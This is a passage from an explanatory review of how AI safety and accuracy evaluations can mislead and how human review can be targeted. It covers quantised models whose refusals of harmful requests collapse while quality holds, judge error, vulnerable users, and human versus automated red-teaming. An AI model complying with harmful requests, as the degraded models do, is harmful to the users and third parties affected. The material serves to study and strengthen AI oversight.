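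Overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. For questions about physical appearance, however, that rise concealed a loss. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

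Accuracy fell on ambiguous questions and rose on the other kind, so this is partial cancellation. The test is split evenly between the two kinds, and a different split would change the overall gain. For Llama, the overall change would be negative if more than about 59% of the questions were ambiguous. Questions might often be ambiguous in practice, for example when people use a chatbot to screen job applicants and give it too little information to justify an answer.

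The losses for Llama and Mistral are large, and the paper reports p-values below 0.001 for all three models. The result for Qwen is less certain because its loss is small and the same set of results includes an impossible p-value of 1.611. Llama also lost accuracy on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability, but the other two models had no significant loss on either.

The second paper concerns quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Developers often check that a compressed model still writes well and assume it is still safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 51 versions of six small models. In each of 36 pairings of a quality measure and a safety measure, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety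 in others.

Kadadekar calls this a direct instance of Simpson's paradox. But different models show opposite relationships, which may cancel in the pooled data without producing a reversal.

The mixed signs are also weak evidence that the models really differ. If quality and safety were unrelated in all six models, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the signs would be mixed 31 times out of 32. The 36 pairings come from the same few models and overlap heavily, so they are not 36 separate tests.

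The individual failures are much more convincing, as Kadadekar acknowledges. Nine compressed versions improved in quality or lost less than 2 points, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell by at least 12 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, quality rose by 8.5 points and refusals fell by 68. When a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 responses, all nine versions still counted as failures. A company that safety-tested only low-quality versions would have released all nine untested. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

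### The same answer for different people

A safety score can also hide differences between users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile that included details such as income, debt and health. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent people with low, medium or high vulnerability.

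When scored without a user profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, the score was the same as without a profile on financial questions and about a point lower on health questions.

The score without a profile is the judge's rating for an unspecified person, not an average over real users, and it turned out to fit the less vulnerable users. But a true average could hide the same problem. If 90% of a service's users got answers that scored 5.5 and the other 10% got answers that scored 3, the average would be 5.25.

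Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this by describing their situation when they ask. They added up to five personal details to the questions, which changed the models' answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile.

The exact scores deserve little weight because nobody checked the AI judge against human experts. A judge that reads about a user's debt and illness may also lower its rating regardless of the answer. The study does show that a rating can depend heavily on what the judge knows about the user, and a human reviewer who sees only the chatbot's answer would probably miss the same problems as a judge without that information.

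### What is an average still good for?

Large differences between models usually remain when the judge changes. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions of the instructions. The order of models with similar rates was much less stable. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the version in 84% of the samples. Zhang also calls MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model stable, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed in about half of the samples.

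Wan and colleagues likewise found that, of two attacks, all eight judges rated the same attack as stronger and differed only on the size of the gap, which ranged from 58 to 91 points.

The formula for judge error explains when a ranking is trustworthy. If the judge has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate on two systems, then

measured difference = (d − f) × true difference.

If the judge has the same error rates on both systems and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the measured difference between the systems has the right sign but is smaller than the true one. With the earlier values of 90% and 5%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17. If the error rates differ between the systems, they can reverse the sign, and they reverse a small gap much more easily than a large one.

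An average is also useful for following one system over time, provided that the requests, the number of attempts and the judge's instructions stay fixed. The mix of requests then cannot cause a reversal, but the judge's error rates may still change if an update changes the style of the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. A developer could guard against changing error rates by having people label a random sample of responses from each version.

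With 400 requests per test and a rate near 10%, the difference between two independent tests has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Using the same requests in both tests usually narrows the margin, but a change of 1 or 2 points from one month to the next will often be due to chance.

A safety ranking also applies only to the conditions of the test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest of five models when it answered harmful questions unaided, but the least safe when it had a document containing the answer. A company that plans to connect a model to its own files should therefore test the model with those files connected.

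For rare and severe harms, the attack success rate may not matter much. If a red team gets a chatbot to help with a serious crime once in 10,000 attempts, the developer has found a weakness that needs fixing. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to find examples, not compare rates.

### What do human red-teamers add?

There is very little evidence on whether automated red-teaming misses certain kinds of harm. If it does, companies could assign their human testers to those. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges and found that automation succeeded more often on most of them, though people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning. The study grouped its results by type of challenge, not by category of harm, so companies cannot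 use it to decide whether to assign people to areas such as fraud or self-harm.

Practitioners often trust people more than automated tools. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available. One argued that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking because machines lack emotional capacity. These opinions may be well founded, but they don't measure what people find that automated tools miss.

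Differences in instructions also make success rates harder to compare. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines the instructions given to people and automated systems in earlier exercises, including how they directed automated systems towards particular harms. If a company tells human testers to explore freely but gives a program a list of harms to target, the difference in their success rates may reflect the instructions more than their abilities.

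The best clue about a specific category is about judging responses rather than producing them, and it suggests that human judges may add most on misinformation. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 responses that the person counted as harmful. Of those 35, 23 answered requests for misinformation, a category it does not cover. The HarmBench classifier also missed misinformation. This is only a hint because the labels came from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true.

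A better study would give people and programs the same system, harm categories, instructions and budget, then count the distinct failures that only people found, because success rates alone could be misleading. Suppose a program finds 40 distinct weaknesses in one category and people find 15. If the program also finds 14 of those 15, people add only one. But if it finds only three, people add 12 that the company would otherwise have missed, even though their success rate may be far lower than the program's.

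## Can known differences be used to decide where people should review?

Like human red-teamers, the people who review an AI's work have limited time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's review capacity does not grow just because its agents produce more code. Differences between segments can show where to use that capacity, if someone can recognise each segment before review.

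### When is a review worth its cost?

Let b be the expected reduction in loss from reviewing a case, and let c be the burden of the review, in the same units. Each review changes the expected total of loss and burden by c − b, so the total is lowest if people review every case where b is greater than c, and no others.

If every error costs the same, b is the fall in the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. In the earlier cancellation example, review removes 4 errors per 100 unusual scans, so a $10 review is worthwhile on those scans if an error costs more than $10 / 0.04 = $250. Review adds errors on routine scans, so it is not worthwhile there even if it is free. The overall error rate is therefore lowest, at 7.2%, when radiologists review only the unusual scans.

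*Counting the Bandages* tested AI reviewers, not people, close to this break-even point. When 5% of drafts contained an error, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes and a full check took 27. The reviewers checked every line in 54% of cases. At other error rates, they switched between checking nothing and checking everything near the point where the two expected times were equal.

With a fixed number of hours, the hospital should rank segments by benefit per hour. Suppose half of the unusual scans are from patients who have had surgery and half are blurred. For 1,000 scans, the invented figures are:

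| Segment | Scans | Errors removed per 100 reviews | Minutes per review | Errors removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 100 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| After surgery | 100 | 5 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Routine | 800 | −1 | 3 | −0.2 |

The hospital should review all the blurred scans before the surgery patients' scans. Each review of a surgery patient's scan removes more errors, but an hour spent on blurred scans removes 0.1 more errors than an hour spent on surgery patients' scans. With 25 hours, radiologists remove 6 errors if they start with the blurred scans and 5 if they start with the surgery patients' scans. After 35 hours they have reviewed all the unusual scans, and they should stop even if they have time left.

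Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove that the best way to spend a fixed budget is to rank people by the expected benefit of treating them divided by the expected cost. In one of their examples, admission to intensive care raises one group's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and occupies a bed for 20 days, while for another group it raises the chance by 5 points and occupies a bed for 5 days. For every 100 beds, admitting the first group saves an average of half a life a day, and admitting the second saves one.

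The ranking depends on how much review helps, which is not the same as how often the AI is wrong. The programmers described earlier fixed only 1 of 12 silent defects in the hardest task, so sending them more defects of that kind would achieve little.

### Choosing a rule from data

A hospital has to estimate these benefits and could use a causal forest. Policy learning instead searches directly for the rule with the best estimated result. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) presents a method for choosing among rules that meet a stated constraint, such as staying within a budget or taking the form of a small decision tree that uses a few easily observed features.

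If a coin flip decided which scans radiologists reviewed, an analyst can test any rule on the same data by using the scans where the flip matched the rule. For "review only unusual scans", these are the reviewed unusual scans, with an error rate of 16%, and the unreviewed routine ones, with a rate of 5%. Unusual scans make up 20% of cases, so the rule's overall error rate is 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 5% = 7.2%. The analyst repeats this for every allowed rule and picks the one with the lowest error rate.

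The search favours rules that did well by chance, as it does with the splits of a causal tree. If review made no difference to any scan, the best of 20 unrelated rules, each estimated with a standard error of 1 point, would still appear on average to remove about 1.9 errors per 100 scans.

When there are more rules to choose from, the one that performs best in the data is more likely to have done so by luck. According to *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025), Athey and Wager's chosen rule is guaranteed to fall short of the best allowed rule by no more than a limit proportional to √(complexity / number of cases), so halving that limit takes four times as many cases. A hospital with modest data should therefore consider only simple rules, and test the selected rule on cases that weren't used to choose it.

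### Two agents with the same accuracy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a test central to its method for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, had 16 agents each answer the same 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents also stated their confidence in each answer. Under the review rule, the company accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

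If the company accepts a share s of the answers, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

s × accuracy of accepted answers + (1 − s) × accuracy after review.

The researchers used half of the questions to find the threshold with the least review that met a target. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. These are the results for two agents with a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
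|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The agents were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. The formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5's accepted answers, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4's.

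However, no clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, which may be optimistic. The people who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues were right only about 74% of the time. With reviewers of that accuracy, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, but GPT-5.4 would not.

The exact 9.6-point gap in the amount of review should also be treated with caution, because agents tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. For example, Qwen 3.7 Plus needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax M3 needed 33.9%, even though they were equally accurate without review and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's rate was higher because its nearest usable threshold gave an accuracy of 87.4%, far above the target.

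The study also shows why a rule needs a safety margin. The researchers chose thresholds that beat each target by 5 points on the first half of the questions. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of those rules passed on the second half, compared with 46% when they aimed for the target itself. The margin was needed partly because the test was strict, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the target.

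### Which human judgements are worth requesting?

Sometimes human judgement is meant to correct an average, not to catch individual errors. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a company that uses AI to predict survey answers and can afford a limited number of answers from real people. For each question, let A be the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human answers, the variance of the estimated average is A / n, so one more answer reduces it by about A / n². The budget is best spent when this reduction is the same for every question, which makes n proportional to √A. A question with four times the remaining variation should therefore get twice as many answers. The full rule also gives more answers to questions that are important or cheap to ask.

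Nobody knows A in advance, so the researchers' method estimates it while using the budget. It starts with three human answers per question, then repeatedly picks the question where another answer seems most valuable, with a bonus for questions whose estimates are still uncertain.

In a simulation with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. With data from a real survey of 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%. The hardest real question had about ten times as much remaining variation as the easiest, but it needed only about three times as many answers because the number of answers grows with the square root of the variation. When Ye and colleagues made the simulated questions more alike, most of the advantage disappeared. An organisation should therefore check how much its segments differ before it builds a complicated system for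 allocating reviewers.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides a single review into ten aspects of the paper, such as clarity and originality. An AI model scored all ten for 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The researchers asked which human judgements would most improve a prediction of each paper's average review score.

With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the prediction was off by about 0.70 on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements of the evidence for a paper's claims, its originality and its significance cut the error to 0.475, about the same as using all ten human judgements without AI (0.481). The method chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list worked as well as a rule that adapts to each case.

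An obvious alternative, asking people about the aspects where they will probably disagree most with the AI, did clearly worse. If an AI always scores papers two points too high, it disagrees with people on every paper, but subtracting two points fixes this without asking anyone. Human judgement is more useful where it varies in ways that the AI's scores cannot predict and that affect the result.

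The three-aspect result is probably too favourable, because Tan and colleagues had an AI model extract the "human judgements" from the same reviews that supplied the scores to predict. The study also measured agreement with past reviewers, not whether the conference would make better decisions.

### Calling a second person when the first disagrees

A hospital can also see whether a person and an AI disagree before it asks for more help. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that this method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements.

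In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They recombined 41,809 existing judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points on average.

If the person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

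h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. For the invented hospital at the start, where radiologists alone were 84% accurate and the software was 92% accurate, the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. Radiologists who saw the software's readings reached only 89%. Real gains will usually be smaller than the formula suggests because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

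The tree's average advantage of 4.45 points also hides a loss in the cases where the AI was wrong. The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice in those cases, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. People who received advice tended to keep their own first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also stopped them benefiting from good advice. The tree was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. It could be the worse choice for an organisation that employs reviewers mainly to stop the AI's mistakes.

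It also costs more, because every case needs one person and 20–49% of cases need a second. It doesn't suit tasks that people do badly, either. On one set of hotel reviews, people spotted fakes 51% of the time and the AI did so 87% of the time. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, so the company would get much better results from the AI alone.

### Why a good rule can stop working

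A rule like this relies on past data, which a software update can make irrelevant. If the update fixes the errors on surgery patients and creates new ones on children, radiologists who follow the rule will review the wrong scans. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require a new test whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes materially.

Another weakness of rules that use a threshold for the AI's confidence is that they need right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones, even though the stated percentages don't have to be accurate. For the 16 agents, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one ranged from 56% to 71%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of the questions.

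Reviewers may also behave differently once they see only selected cases. If radiologists review only unusual scans, the share of wrong readings they see rises from 8% to 20%. They may become more alert, since people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But a full day of difficult scans could tire them, and they might lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. So a hospital should have radiologists work under the new rule during the trial, instead of predicting its effect from a period when they reviewed everything.

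Incentives are a problem even for a well-chosen rule. Knowledge at Wharton summarises research by Bastani and Cachon, who found that paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, while skimming catches none. If the company pays a bonus for every correct result, care is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

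AI error rate × 0.8 × bonus ≥ $1.

The bonus must be at least $12.50 if the AI errs 10% of the time and $125 if it errs 1%. Checking only a random tenth of the results doesn't save money, because the bonus then has to be ten times as large. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rare.

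The proposed remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a $25 bonus for each one caught is enough in this example, however accurate the AI is, and costs an average of $1 per case. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. The theory also assumes that people respond only to money, which may not be true of most radiologists.

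Sending people the cases where errors are concentrated also lowers the cost of oversight. With the same figures, the bonus for a correct result would be about $16 if radiologists reviewed all scans and about $6 if they reviewed only unusual ones. Bastani and Cachon likewise found that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

### Auditing a random sample everywhere

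The most basic objection is that if a hospital stops reviewing routine scans, it also stops learning about them. The usual reply is to keep auditing a random sample in every segment. Tan and colleagues recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases, to find errors the rule would miss and to supply new data for updating it.

A small audit can miss small changes in the error rate. If the hospital audits 2% of 8,000 routine scans, it checks 160. With a true error rate of 5%, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the audit would probably detect a rise to 15% but not to 6%. The auditors also need a more reliable way to find the correct answer than ordinary review, which in this example slightly reduces accuracy on routine scans.

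*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to audit as few decisions as possible while limiting the share of the AI's errors that go uncaught. The method learns from past audits, so it can adapt when the AI changes. But it assumes that every audited error gets corrected, and its target can conflict with the aim of making the fewest errors overall. In the cancellation example, half of the software's errors are on routine scans because those scans are so common. To keep uncaught errors to 10% or less, radiologists would have to review most routine scans, where their review adds more errors than it removes.

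Random audits are weakest at catching rare, serious errors. If one routine scan in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a random audit of 160 scans has an 85% chance of finding none. A rule learned from data can miss rare problems too. Tan and colleagues' method never selected ethics for human judgement, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. The researchers suggest deciding in advance that people will always judge certain matters, such as ethics or safety, regardless of the data. For the conference papers, this required one extra judgement per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.
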